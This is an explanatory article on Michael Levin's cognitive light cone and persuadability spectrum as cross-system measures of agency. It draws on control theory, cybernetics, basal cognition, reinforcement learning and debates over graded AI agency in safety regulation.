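# Cognitive light cones and the persuadability spectrum as measures of agency

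## Goals, feedback and agency in degrees

The cognitive light cone and the persuadability spectrum are measures of agency, a system's capacity to pursue goals. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposed them for comparing systems of any kind, from single cells to software. He introduced the light cone in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) and set out the spectrum in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). His wider framework, TAME, is named after the second paper.

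Comparing the agency of a bacterium, a dog, a company and a chatbot requires a measure that applies to all four. Brain size is some guide to the dog's agency, but the bacterium and the company have no brain. A written test suits the chatbot but excludes the dog. Levin proposes comparing systems by the goals they pursue, regardless of what they are made of or where they came from. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) accordingly define an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and they allow that viruses, computer programs and corporations can qualify. This definition depends on the word "goal", which has a narrow engineering sense here.

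### Feedback and set points

The sense comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a machine's behaviour within bounds. The standard example is a room thermostat. Billman (2020) lists the parts in *Homeostasis*, an essay on how bodies regulate themselves. There is a variable to control (the temperature of the room), a sensor (a thermometer) and an effector (the heater or cooler). A comparator between the sensor and the effector stores a set point, the value chosen on the dial, and calculates the error, which is the difference between the set point and the current reading.

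If the set point is 20 degrees and the room cools to 18, the comparator calculates an error of 2 from the thermometer's reading, and the heater comes on. As the room warms, the error shrinks until it falls below some tolerance, say half a degree, and the heater switches off. In the notation of *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, the heater runs until |DT − T| < ΔT, where DT is the desired temperature, T the actual one and ΔT the tolerance. If someone then opens a window and the temperature drops, the error reappears and the heater starts again, although no part of the device detects windows. This is negative feedback, in which the result of the system's action returns to it as input and the correction opposes the deviation. Positive feedback adds to a deviation and so produces growth.

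Billman contrasts feedback with feedforward control. A furnace wired to a sensor on the window could start heating before the room had cooled. Feedforward control requires information about the disturbance, whereas a thermostat needs only the difference between the room's temperature and the target. In animals, this information comes from learning and experience, which is why an athlete's heart speeds up before the starting pistol fires.

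In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed the feedback loop as the basic unit of behaviour, in place of the reflex arc, in which a stimulus simply triggers a response. They called the unit "test-operate-test-exit", or TOTE. As Numan (2015) explains in *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior*, the test compares the outcome so far with the expected one. A mismatch keeps the behaviour going, and a match ends it. In a thermostat, the comparison is the test, heating is the operation and switching off is the exit. TOTE divides feedback into stages, but feedback is often continuous, as when a driver steers a car. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* raises this objection to treating all feedback as TOTE. Levin nonetheless uses the TOTE loop as his basic picture of a goal-seeking system,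 because the same architecture can work with many kinds of sensor and effector at many sizes.

A goal, in this sense, is a state that a system acts to reach or keep despite disturbance. The system need not be aware of the state or want it as a person would. Levin and Resnik reserve "purpose" for more advanced agents that can think about their own goals. But they call a household thermostat an agent, which other writers dispute.

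Living bodies run many such loops, and the one that controls blood pressure has two features that the thermostat lacks. Pressure in the arteries is the product of the volume of blood per heartbeat, the number of beats per minute and the resistance of the vessels. Receptors in the artery walls fire faster as pressure rises, a cluster of nerve cells in the brainstem compares the pressure with the set point, and nerves running to the heart and vessels carry the correction. The body can adjust any of the three factors, so it can reach the same pressure in several ways. The set point can also change. During exercise, the nervous system raises it, so heart rate and pressure climb together.

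Competence is how well a system reaches its goals by varied means when something obstructs it. Levin calls this intelligence, after a definition by the psychologist William James. If a system's set point can be changed, an outsider who learns how to change it can alter what the system does without rebuilding the machinery.

### A classification of behaviour from 1943

Attempts to sort machines and organisms by one scheme long predate Levin's work. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) published such a scheme in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The device had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it, and their classification places prediction at the top.

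By behaviour they mean any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. What goes on within the object they leave aside. They then divide behaviour, and divide it again:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of the energy, and passive otherwise. A bird soaring on air currents is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock fails this test. It runs in an orderly way, but towards no final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes.
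- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. The torpedo's does. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for any correction.
- Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source to which it reacts. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

Predictions can be of different orders. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it foresees only one path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a bow requires a still higher order of prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues speculate that the ability to make higher-order predictions accounts for part of the gap between humans and other mammals. Under this scheme, a thermostat would be in the same class as the amoeba.

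The best support in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" for treating machines and organisms together is a failure they share. A machine built to chase a moving light can overshoot, receive a stronger signal, swing back too hard and oscillate ever more widely until it misses. Similarly, when a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more as the glass approaches, and the water spills. The essay infers that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. This is a conjecture based on the likeness, and the essay reports no experiment to support it, but it illustrates the hoped-for benefit of describing machines and organisms in a common vocabulary.

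The 1943 scheme is a tree of yes-or-no divisions, with degrees only at the last branch. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledge that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily and that many other classifications would do. In both of his papers, Levin adapts the scheme into a continuum running from the simplest mechanisms to complex thought. This change requires a further argument, which he draws mainly from biology.

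### Cognition without a sharp lower boundary

Part of it comes from basal cognition, the study of memory, learning and decision-making in cells, tissues and organisms without brains. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, describe the programme as a leading edge of cognitive science's two-decade expansion beyond animals with brains. One of its subjects is the bacterium from the opening comparison. As a bacterium moves towards food, it uses a time delay in its sensing, so the recent past affects where it goes next. Levin counts the delay as a kind of memory, and its use as an early form of anticipation. Slime moulds, which are single-celled or nearly so, can learn to cross a bridge of salt to reach a reward, and the salt itself, stored in the body, is the record of the experience.

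Levin concludes from such cases that cognition has no sharp lower boundary. He reasons that every capacity evolved from simpler versions of itself, so "true" cognition did not begin at any one point in the history of life. Each human being also develops continuously from a group of cells into a thinking individual, and bioengineers can now combine living and artificial parts into intermediates between almost any two kinds of thing. These premises are sound enough, but the conclusion does not quite follow from them, because a gradual process can still cross a real threshold, as water does when it is slowly heated until it boils. Levin and Resnik themselves write that a system must show persistence and plasticity to have any intelligence at all, meaning that it keeps working towards a goal despite difficulty and can reach it from different starting points. A thermostat meets this condition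 but a lump of granite does not, which is why they deny believing that all matter has a mind. This minimum is somewhat at odds with the claim that there is no sharp boundary, unless persistence and plasticity themselves emerge gradually.

The other support is philosophical and comes from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a way of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly on them. Anyone who plays against a chess program does this. Tracing the code would in principle give the exact next move, but hardly any player could do it, and assuming that the program wants to keep its queen works rather well. Levin calls his approach a kind of intentional stance, extended beyond brains and behaviour, and he and Dennett applied it to cells in *Cognition all the way down* (2020). On this view, to say that a tissue has a goal is to hypothesise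 that describing it in terms of goals will give better prediction and control than the alternatives, and experiments test that hypothesis. Levin thinks it is as bad scientifically to withhold such terms where they would help as to use them where they would not. The drawback is that findings of agency depend partly on the observer, as Levin and Resnik accept, so a more skilful experimenter may find more agency in the same tissue.

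Both measures concern what a system detects, stores and does, all of which an outsider can test, so they don't bear directly on consciousness. The 2019 paper makes no claims about first-person experience apart from a few remarks at its end. The 2022 paper also concentrates on function, though it closes with Levin's view that sentience is tied to goal-directed activity. Levin and Resnik include consciousness in a list of 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, but they set aside the question of how or why experience arises. A high place on either measure is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a system has experiences.

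### Tools, agents and degrees in AI safety

Writers on AI safety have also come to prefer degrees, for more practical reasons. People commonly divide AI into tools, which carry out instructions, and agents, which work out for themselves how to reach an objective. This division has been hard to apply, even to systems from the same year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classed current AI systems as tools because they responded to individual prompts and kept no objectives between interactions. Earlier that year, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, had pointed to existing commercial agent products. Its contributors declined to say which systems were agents, and instead described systems as having agent-like properties "to varying degrees".

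*The AI Risk Spectrum* also gives a reason to expect the line to keep moving. Real tasks require changing plans when circumstances change, and a system that needs a person to approve each step is worth less to its buyer than one that does not. If that is right, developers will add agency gradually, and there will be no obvious point at which a rule written for agents should take effect.

The argument for grading agency in regulation is that oversight should be proportionate to an agent's independence. Some AI agents only execute a workflow set by a programmer, while others act independently, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that a framework without levels would apply identical standards to both. Those standards would either burden simple agents for no benefit or leave independent ones without proper oversight. *An Onto-Relational-Sophic Framework for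 Governing Synthetic Minds* (2026) similarly criticizes the choice between "agent" and "tool", and adds that a system may change category as its capabilities develop.

People can agree that agency comes in degrees without agreeing on which property varies. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes five levels. Rule-based expert systems are at the first level, and the game-playing program AlphaZero is at the second because it optimises a reward. AutoGPT, a program that sets its own sub-tasks, is at the fourth. The fifth is for systems that interact with other agents, such as CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Interacting with other agents is different from having more independence, so the levels rank systems by more than one property.

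*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) avoids that trouble by separating agency from autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally, which grows with the tools a system can use, and autonomy as the extent to which the system runs without a user's involvement. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, even if nobody supervises it. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for approval has more agency and less autonomy. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses three dimensions.

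Calculator access and requests for approval are useful to grade when all the systems are software products with users. These criteria don't apply to the bacterium or the dog, so a regulator who wanted to know whether a new AI system had more agency than an animal or a company would have to look for a quantity they all have.

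## The cognitive light cone: how far a system's goals reach

Levin proposes the size of a system's goals as such a quantity. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the idea with sugar. A bacterium tracks the concentration of sugar immediately around it. A person can buy sugar and store it for a cake, and can also work towards stable world food prices over the coming century, beyond their own lifetime. The cognitive light cone is the region of space and time that a system's goals cover, out to the most distant events the system tries to regulate.

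Levin's 2019 paper words the definition in two ways. In the abstract, the boundary encloses the events that a system "can measure, model, and try to affect". In the main text, it is the most distant set of events that the system can measure and attempts to regulate. Both wordings require that information about the event reach the system and that the system act on the event. The word "model" appears only in the abstract, but the definition is incomplete without it, because a system cannot measure future events and can include them in its cone only by predicting them.

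Levin and Resnik now describe the cone as the area of spacetime in which states can motivate corrective action and stress. Stress here corresponds to the error a thermostat's comparator calculates. The definition no longer mentions measuring or modelling, and a state counts if it can move the system to act. Suppose an engineer campaigns for safer storage of nuclear waste to protect people who will live near it in 10,000 years. She cannot measure anything about them, and her model of their world is probably wrong, so it is doubtful whether they fall within her cone as Levin defined it in 2019. They clearly do under the 2026 definition, because concern for them makes her act. Levin and Resnik also allow that an agent can promote a goal it will never fully reach, as a political organisation may when it works towards a just society. The newer cone is therefore larger for anyone with ambitious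 aims. It is also harder to check from outside, because an experimenter can record what a sensor detects more easily than what might motivate the system.

### The diagram

Levin draws the cone as a region on a graph. The vertical axis is time, with the system's present at the centre, past events it may remember below, and future events it may be able to anticipate above. The horizontal axis compresses the three dimensions of space into distance from the system. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues explain that the region is usually widest at the present and narrows in both directions because memories become less reliable further back and predictions less accurate further ahead. They call the resulting diamond or spinning-top shape a simplification.

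The lower half of the drawing shows what the system remembers, not its goals. A system cannot change the past, so memory belongs in the diagram only because it helps the system act on the present and future, as the bacterium's time delay helps it swim towards food. Two systems with the same goals but different memories would have different cones.

Levin's examples are a tick, a dog and a human being. The tick senses and acts only right beside itself, and has little memory or ability to anticipate. The dog remembers a good deal but hardly plans ahead, and it cares only about events nearby. Humans vary greatly, but Levin estimates that on average they have a memory of about a hundred years and can anticipate decades ahead. They often act to change events far away, sometimes on the scale of the planet or beyond.

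These sizes are illustrations, as the different figures for the dog show. In a caption, Levin writes that it is impossible to get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. His main text sets the limits at the adjacent town and next month, while Doctor and colleagues set them at 100 miles and two months. Neither source reports an experiment to support its figures.

Levin suggests how a cone could grow. A very simple organism can have preferences only about what is happening now and right next to it. An animal that learns by association can pursue something neutral, such as a sound, because it has led to food before, and so can act on events several steps removed from it. Levin sets no upper limit on this growth and expects engineers to eventually build systems with larger cones than ours.

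### Several selves in one body

Levin also uses goals to define a self, which is the set of parts that work together towards a particular goal state. A swarm, the animals in it, their organs, their cells and even the chemical networks inside the cells can each have goals. Each therefore has its own cone, and the cones overlap. Levin denies that any one level has to be primary. He expects that an outsider can influence each level more or less separately, because each responds to different rewards and punishments.

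In *From reinforcement learning to agency*, Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2024) use the example of a trained rat to defend the idea that a group of cells can have a goal that none of its members has. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell experiences both events, so the association between them belongs to the rat as a whole.

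Doctor and colleagues describe how cells could merge into a larger self. Gap junctions are channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, some of the calcium passes to its neighbours. Nothing marks where the calcium came from, so a neighbour cannot distinguish it from the effect of its own injury. The cells now share information about the injury as a group. A lone cell works towards becoming two cells, whereas a connected group can work towards a limb with the right number of fingers. Levin stresses that the cells in a body are as selfish as any bacterium, and that the only difference is the larger self they serve. He regards cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell's cone shrinks back to the scale of a single cell.

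Because of this nesting, the size of a body's cone depends on which level one considers. Levin looks for the set points that each level defends, and he acknowledges that finding them is hard work, especially in unfamiliar systems.

### Senses, effects and the light cone of physics

The reach of a system's goals can differ from the reach of its senses. People can see the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, with the naked eye, but nobody tries to regulate anything there. Conversely, a couple may save for the education of an unborn grandchild, whom they cannot sense. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), Levin specifies that distances in the diagram represent the size of the goals a system can represent and work towards, not how far it can sense. This is a change from the 2019 caption, in which an individual's senses and effectors helped determine how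 far from itself it could measure and modify conditions.

Effects can also reach much further than goals. Photosynthetic bacteria filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen over hundreds of millions of years, but no bacterium measured that oxygen or corrected it towards a target. An earthquake has large effects but no goals. Doctor and colleagues therefore exclude the range of a system's effects, along with the range of its senses, from the cone.

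The name comes from physics. An event, such as the flash of a lamp, can influence some later events and could have been influenced by some earlier ones. All other events are too far away for even light to connect them to the flash in the time available. *Chukchi Myths perspective on Special Relativity* (2025) describes the boundary between events that light could connect to the flash and those it couldn't as a double cone centred on the flash. On a graph with time running upwards, the two cones meet in a point at the present and widen in both directions by 300,000 kilometres for every second. Levin's region has the opposite shape, widest at the present and narrowing towards the past and future.

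The physical cone is also the same for everything at a given place and time, while a dog and its owner in the same room have very different cognitive cones. In the 2022 paper, Levin draws a parallel with special relativity because the diagram shows which capacities are "forever inaccessible to a given agent". But he also says that an agent's boundaries can shift during its lifetime. "Forever" can then mean only as long as the agent's abilities stay the same, whereas nothing can learn to travel faster than light.

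### A bacterium and a person in numbers

Rough figures for *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, show how much the size of a cone depends on choices that the definition leaves open. The cell is about 2 micrometres long and swims at roughly 25 micrometres per second. It detects whether conditions are improving by comparing a chemical's current concentration with its concentration a few seconds ago. If its memory lasts four seconds, it can swim 4 × 25 = 100 micrometres in that time, which is a natural first estimate of the cone's reach in space.

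Other estimates are equally reasonable. About once a second, the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a new random direction, so after four runs it will typically be only 25 × √4 = 50 micrometres from its starting point. It also detects only the molecules that touch its surface, so a strict reading of "measure" gives a reach of 2 micrometres. The four-second estimate for the future assumes that the cell looks as far forward as back, but memory alone does not determine how far ahead it anticipates. One second, the length of a run, is equally plausible. If the goal is to divide, the period grows to 20 minutes even under ideal conditions.

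For a person with plans on a planetary scale, Levin's figures suggest a reach of half the Earth's circumference, or 20,000 kilometres, and perhaps 30 years into the future. That is about 200 billion times further in space and 240 million times further ahead in time than the bacterium's 100 micrometres and four seconds. These ratios are less useful than their precision suggests, because the two estimates come from different procedures. The bacterium's reach is its speed multiplied by its memory. The same calculation for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second for a hundred years gives 4.4 million kilometres, over eleven times the distance to the Moon, which is unrelated to anyone's goals. The choice of goal matters even more. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the ultimate fate of the Sun, some five billion years away, but the same people also have short-term goals, such as cooking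 dinner.

| System and chosen goal or limit | Reach in space | Reach ahead in time |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, molecules at its surface | 2 micrometres | 1 second |
| *E. coli*, swimming straight for the length of its memory | 100 micrometres | 4 seconds |
| *E. coli*, dividing | a few micrometres | 20 minutes |
| Person, cooking dinner | a few metres | 1 hour |
| Person, planetary plans | 20,000 kilometres | 30 years |
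| Person, the fate of the Sun | 150 million kilometres | 5 billion years |

The person ranks above the bacterium on every line, so their order is reliable despite the unreliable numbers. A dog and a crow are much closer together, and their order could easily depend on the choice of goal.

### Attempts at a formula

A simulation avoids some of these choices, because the programmer can read the set points directly. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* measures the cone this way, using virtual embryos whose cells can pass their stress to one another. It defines a cell's cone as the farthest distance the cell can use as a set point for its next activity. Sharing stress increased this distance at first, as one would expect if communication enlarges goals. This measure is a length, so it covers only the horizontal axis of the diagram.

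Seifert and colleagues, who include Levin, call Levin's framework "largely qualitative" so far and look for a fuller mathematics in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the standard mathematical setting, an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state with some probability. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Seifert and colleagues represent a goal by setting the reward to 0 until the agent reaches the goal state and to 1 when it does.

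Their list of ingredients also includes a discount factor, which specifies how much less a delayed reward is worth than an immediate one. They do not connect it with the cone, but it gives a simple estimate of the cone's reach into the future. Call the factor g, a number between 0 and 1. In the formula that *Reward Bases* gives for standard reinforcement learning, the value V of the present state is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

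V = E(r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …)

Here rₙ is the reward n steps from now and E is the average over possible outcomes. The weights 1, g, g², and so on add up to 1/(1 − g), so the agent values a steady reward as if it lasted that many steps at full weight and then stopped. This number of steps is the agent's effective horizon, which is 10 if g is 0.9, 100 if g is 0.99, and 1,000 if g is 0.999. Converting steps into time requires knowing how long a step lasts. If *E. coli* made ten decisions a second, a horizon of four seconds would be 40 steps, which corresponds to a g of 0.975.

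The horizon has no sharp edge. With g at 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has 37 per cent of its full weight, and a goal about 458 steps away has 1 per cent. Either number of steps could be used as the cone's boundary in time, but the formula can't give the cone's width because it contains no distances in space.

Programmers also choose g for reasons that have little to do with goals. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, the discount factor is used to keep the infinite sum finite and model uncertainty about the future. In *Playing optical tweezers with deep reinforcement learning* (2020), a program using optical tweezers, which hold and move microscopic particles with a laser, had to reach a destination without collisions. With the usual value of 0.99 it performed very poorly, probably because much of a long path lay outside the microscope's field of view, where rewards were hard to predict.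 It earned the highest average reward with a value of 0.86, which shortened the horizon from 100 steps to about 7, although the task was the same.

Nobody sets g for an animal, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour, together with the reward. Seifert and colleagues point out that any behaviour can be fitted by some reward function, so a good fit does not prove that the animal has a goal. They suggest moving the organism to a new environment and checking whether its policy changes to its benefit. Exponential discounting and fixed time steps may not suit animals either. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* calls such assumptions simplistic. Bacteria may maximise a different quantity from V. Seifert and colleagues cite evidence that bacteria following a chemical gradient maximise what they get in the worst case, since their neighbours soon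 consume whatever they are all swimming towards.

A horizon also leaves out the content of a goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, cite theoretical work suggesting that rewards cannot fully express every meaningful goal. They instead define a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience. In one of their examples, someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. Both may think equally far ahead and cover the same ground, in which case their cones would match even though their goals differ.

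Seifert and colleagues modelled anticipation in a single cell. The cell makes copies of a gene's message, called mRNA, at a rate α, and each copy breaks down at a rate β. They set α equal to the brightness of the central pixel in a video and found that the number of copies at one moment carried information about the brightness some time later. The average number n follows dn/dt = α − βn, so it tracks a running average of recent brightness over a period of about 1/β. This average predicts future brightness because brightness in a natural scene tends to persist. In *E. coli*, mRNA typically lasts for minutes, so this mechanism would give the cell a memory of minutes, compared with the four seconds used in the swimming estimate. But the model includes no goal that the prediction helps the cell to reach, so the calculation cannot show where the edge of a cone lies.

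### Care as the quantity measured

Doctor and colleagues propose that the cone measures care. They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it. In practice, a system cares about whatever it spends energy trying to achieve. In their account, extending care to others takes only a small step. Once the feedback loop that monitors an agent's own condition has sensors that face outwards, another being's stress becomes an error for the agent to correct.

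They draw two regions on one graph. The physical light cone contains the states that an agent could reach from its present state, and the care light cone contains the states that matter to it. Each may include states that the other lacks. In their chess example, every point is a position on the board. A player who has lost both rooks and the queen may still hope for a checkmate that requires those pieces, and so care about a position that is out of reach. Other positions are reachable under the rules but lie outside the player's care cone because the player cannot calculate that far ahead. The second case treats a limit on skill as a limit on care. A beginner who sees only two moves ahead may still care about winning forty moves later, so competence needs to be measured separately from care.

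Doctor and colleagues also replace the sharp boundary with a probability distribution, which may be split into separate patches. Someone who emigrated, for example, might care about events in two towns and nowhere in between, so no single radius would describe their concerns.

The hardest case for the care version is its own central example, the bodhisattva of Mahayana Buddhism, who vows to attain awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings throughout space and time. Doctor and colleagues conclude that this commitment makes the care cone infinite while leaving the physical cone unchanged. They concede that a person who took the vow would probably not notice the change. If a vow is enough, someone who resolved this morning to help distant strangers has the same care cone as someone who has worked for them for years. Elsewhere they describe concern as being "willing and able to spend energy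 to monitor and control", a stricter test under which most people who take the vow would still have a finite cone. They also state that goals cease to exist if the care cone extends over all possible states, which would leave the bodhisattva without any goals.

Doctor and colleagues also rank two figures below the bodhisattva whose concerns extend just as far. One is someone who vows to subjugate everyone in space and time for personal pleasure. The other is Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, who wants to prevent every being everywhere from awakening. Doctor and colleagues argue that personal wants are few and predictable, and that keeping beings as they are takes less measuring and modifying than helping each of them to flourish. These may be good reasons, but they concern the variety and difficulty of what an agent tries to do, which axes for distance and time cannot represent.

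### What a measurement would need

Levin calls his diagram semi-quantitative and writes that much more work is needed before researchers in animal behaviour or AI could apply it directly. Most obviously, it lacks a test procedure. An experimenter could disturb a system's surroundings at increasing distances, or delay the consequences of its actions for longer and longer, and record where it stops making corrections. For instance, a dog could work for food that arrived later and later. Since responses would fade gradually, the experimenter would have to fix a cut-off in advance, such as the point at which the dog responds in half of the trials. The result would still be a minimum, because the definition concerns the largest goals that a system *can* pursue, and a better trainer might get the dog to wait longer.

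Many goals also have no obvious size in metres. A cell that keeps its acidity constant regulates a chemical value, and *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* describes cells and tissues as operating in physiological, genetic and anatomical "spaces" as well as in ordinary space. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* therefore treats the two-axis picture as an approximation of one with more dimensions. Each added dimension would need its own unit.

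Even with only two axes, there is no rule for combining them. Suppose an oak regulates its growth for centuries within a few metres, and a swallow migrates between continents within a year. The oak's cone extends further in time and the swallow's extends further in space, so we can't say which is larger without a way to convert metres into years. Relativity converts between distance and time using the speed of light, which is the same for all observers. The nearest equivalent in Levin's paper is a "maximum cognitive rate", the speed at which information travels across an agent's body. That speed differs between an oak and a swallow, so it could not put their cones on a common scale.

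## The persuadability spectrum: what it takes to change a system's behaviour

Levin's second measure, the persuadability spectrum, ranks systems by the kind of intervention that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. A clock that runs slow needs a screwdriver, while a colleague who keeps missing deadlines may need only a good reason to meet them. Levin wants to determine each system's place on the spectrum by experiment.

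### Four waypoints

Levin marks four points on the spectrum as examples and expects other systems to fall between them.

A mechanical clock is at the far left of the spectrum. Rewards and arguments have no effect on it, so the only way to change its behaviour is to alter the hardware, for instance by shortening the pendulum. Whoever does this must know the mechanism well, because a change in the wrong place may stop the clock.

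The thermostat comes next, because a person can change its set point without altering the hardware. They must know how to read and write the set point, but they don't need to know how the system will reach it. The dial works the same way whether it controls a gas boiler or an electric heater.

The third waypoint is an animal that can learn, such as a dog. Experience changes its goals, so a trainer only has to supply rewards and punishments and needn't know how the dog's brain stores the lesson. Levin gives the example of a pigeon that has to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer working from the bottom up would have to read the visual signals from individual neurons, classify the videos, and then stimulate other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and press it. Levin does not expect this to become possible in our lifetimes. Training the pigeon achieves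 the same result because the bird's own brain learns to classify the videos and controls its movements.

Human beings are at the far right of the spectrum, because a rational argument can radically change their behaviour. Levin requires that the listener understand the argument and be moved by it, rather than just respond to a signal. For example, a fire alarm empties a building as a signal, while an engineer's report that the building is unsafe works as an argument and may fail if the occupants find a mistake in it. The message carries very little energy, and its large effects come from the listener's thinking. Levin points out that being open to argument is also a weakness, since an existential or sceptical argument can leave a person depressed.

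The knowledge needed to change a system's behaviour falls from the clock to the thermostat to the dog, but Levin does not say what a person needs to know in order to argue. Arguing requires no knowledge of the listener's brain, so the trend holds for knowledge of the mechanism. It may not hold for knowledge in general, because the speaker has to know the listener's language and something of what the listener already believes, whereas a dog trainer can manage with treats.

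### The rule for placing a system

To place a new system, an experimenter tries different ways of relating to it and compares what each gains with what it costs. Levin states the rule in words, which amount to this:

payoff of a method = (prediction and control gained) / (effort and knowledge put in)

A system's place on the spectrum depends on which method works best for changing its behaviour. It belongs near the clock if that method is rewiring, and near the dog if it is training.

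The ratio compares methods applied to one system, so it can't be used to rank different systems. Levin ranks a person above a thermostat because argument is a more sophisticated method than adjusting a set point, even when it is slower. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes the spectrum more simply, as how much effort it takes to induce a behaviour, with more persuadable systems having more agency. Taken literally, that would rank the thermostat above the person, since turning a dial takes a second and changing someone's mind about politics can take years.

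Prediction matters as well as control. Newton's laws predict the path of a ball released at the top of a hill, but not the path of a live mouse. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an observer can predict the ball's path by studying the landscape, but needs to know how the mouse perceives the landscape to predict where it will go. The same rule can be a reason not to describe a system in mental terms. A thermos keeps soup hot and juice cold, but Levin denies that it knows which to do, because no theory of thermos cognition explains thermoses or improves their design better than thermodynamics does.

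Levin and Resnik also judge a way of describing a system by whether it leads to new discoveries. They acknowledge that this becomes clear only over decades, so efficiency of control is the more immediate guide.

### Four ways to heat a room

Suppose a thermostat is holding a room at 20 degrees, and the tenant wants it at 22 for a week, or 168 hours.

She could disconnect the thermostat, watch a thermometer, and open or close the boiler valve by hand as the temperature drifts. This takes little knowledge, but she has to do all the regulating herself and stay awake to do it.

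She could instead rewire the thermostat. Many thermostats sense temperature with a component whose electrical resistance rises as it cools. An extra resistor of the right size would make the thermostat read two degrees too low, so it would hold the room at 22 with its dial still at 20. Say she needs ten hours to learn how the circuit works and two to make the change.

A person can change a thermostat's setting in a minute by turning the dial, but spending that minute talking to it would leave the room at 20 degrees.

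| Method | What the tenant must know | Time spent | Hours at 22 degrees | Hours at 22 degrees per hour spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working the valve | How the valve turns and how fast the room responds | 168 hours | 168 | 1 |
| Rewiring the thermostat | How the circuit measures temperature | 12 hours | 168 | 14 |
| Turning the dial | Where the dial is and what its numbers mean | 1 minute | 168 | 10,080 |
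| Pleading | A language | 1 minute | 0 | 0 |

The times are invented, but turning the dial is 720 times faster than rewiring, so it would still be faster if one of the times were wrong by a factor of a hundred. The thermostat belongs at the second waypoint.

A voice-operated thermostat would complicate the last row only slightly. The words "twenty-two degrees" might change its set point, as turning a dial would, but adding that a guest feels the cold would make no difference.

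### Placing a system too far left or too far right

Pleading with the thermostat places it too far to the right on the spectrum. Levin describes this error as attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats or simple AIs without any gain in prediction or control. Working the valve by hand places the system too far to the left. This gives up the benefits of control from above, and in a complex system the micromanagement soon becomes impossible.

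Scientists have traditionally guarded against the first error. Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, advises against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Levin and Resnik reject it as a bias towards the left, and animism as a bias towards the right. Levin Lab calls an unwarranted fear of attributing too much agency, combined with a lack of concern about attributing too little, "teleophobia". Levin considers the two errors equally bad because, as *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* argues, both make dealings with a system less effective.

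For that reason, both errors do harm, but which one is worse depends on the system. Pleading with a thermostat wastes a minute, while rewiring it wastes twelve hours. With a charging bull, reasoning is the worse error, because a person who tries it is more likely to be hurt than one who relies on a fence.

A better argument for Levin's approach is that one error is harder to notice than the other. Pleading fails immediately, but rewiring works, so a person who always rewires may never discover that the system has a dial. Levin believes that biologists have made this mistake with living tissue, and he cites experiments in which small signals redirect its growth. Trying a higher-level method on an unfamiliar system often takes little effort, and even a failure is informative.

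### What the ratio leaves open

The table put knowledge and effort on one scale by counting the hours needed to learn about the circuit. Levin's rule leaves open whether to include those hours. An electrician who already understood the circuit would spend only two hours, which raises the payoff of rewiring from 14 to 84. A landlord with a thousand identical rooms would get almost the same figure, because he would learn about the circuit only once. The result therefore depends on how many systems there are and who has already studied them, since people can reuse knowledge but must repeat the effort for each system. Animal training seems to take little work partly because people have been practising it for millennia.

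The rule also does not specify which behaviours count. Only rewiring would work if the tenant wanted the room at 45 degrees and the dial stopped at 30, or if she wanted the thermostat to ring a bell. The device is at the second waypoint for temperatures on its dial and at the first for almost everything else. A person's position also depends on the behaviour, since aspirin can lower a fever but no argument will. Placing a system on the spectrum therefore requires naming the behaviour or averaging over a fair sample of behaviours, and Levin gives no method for choosing one.

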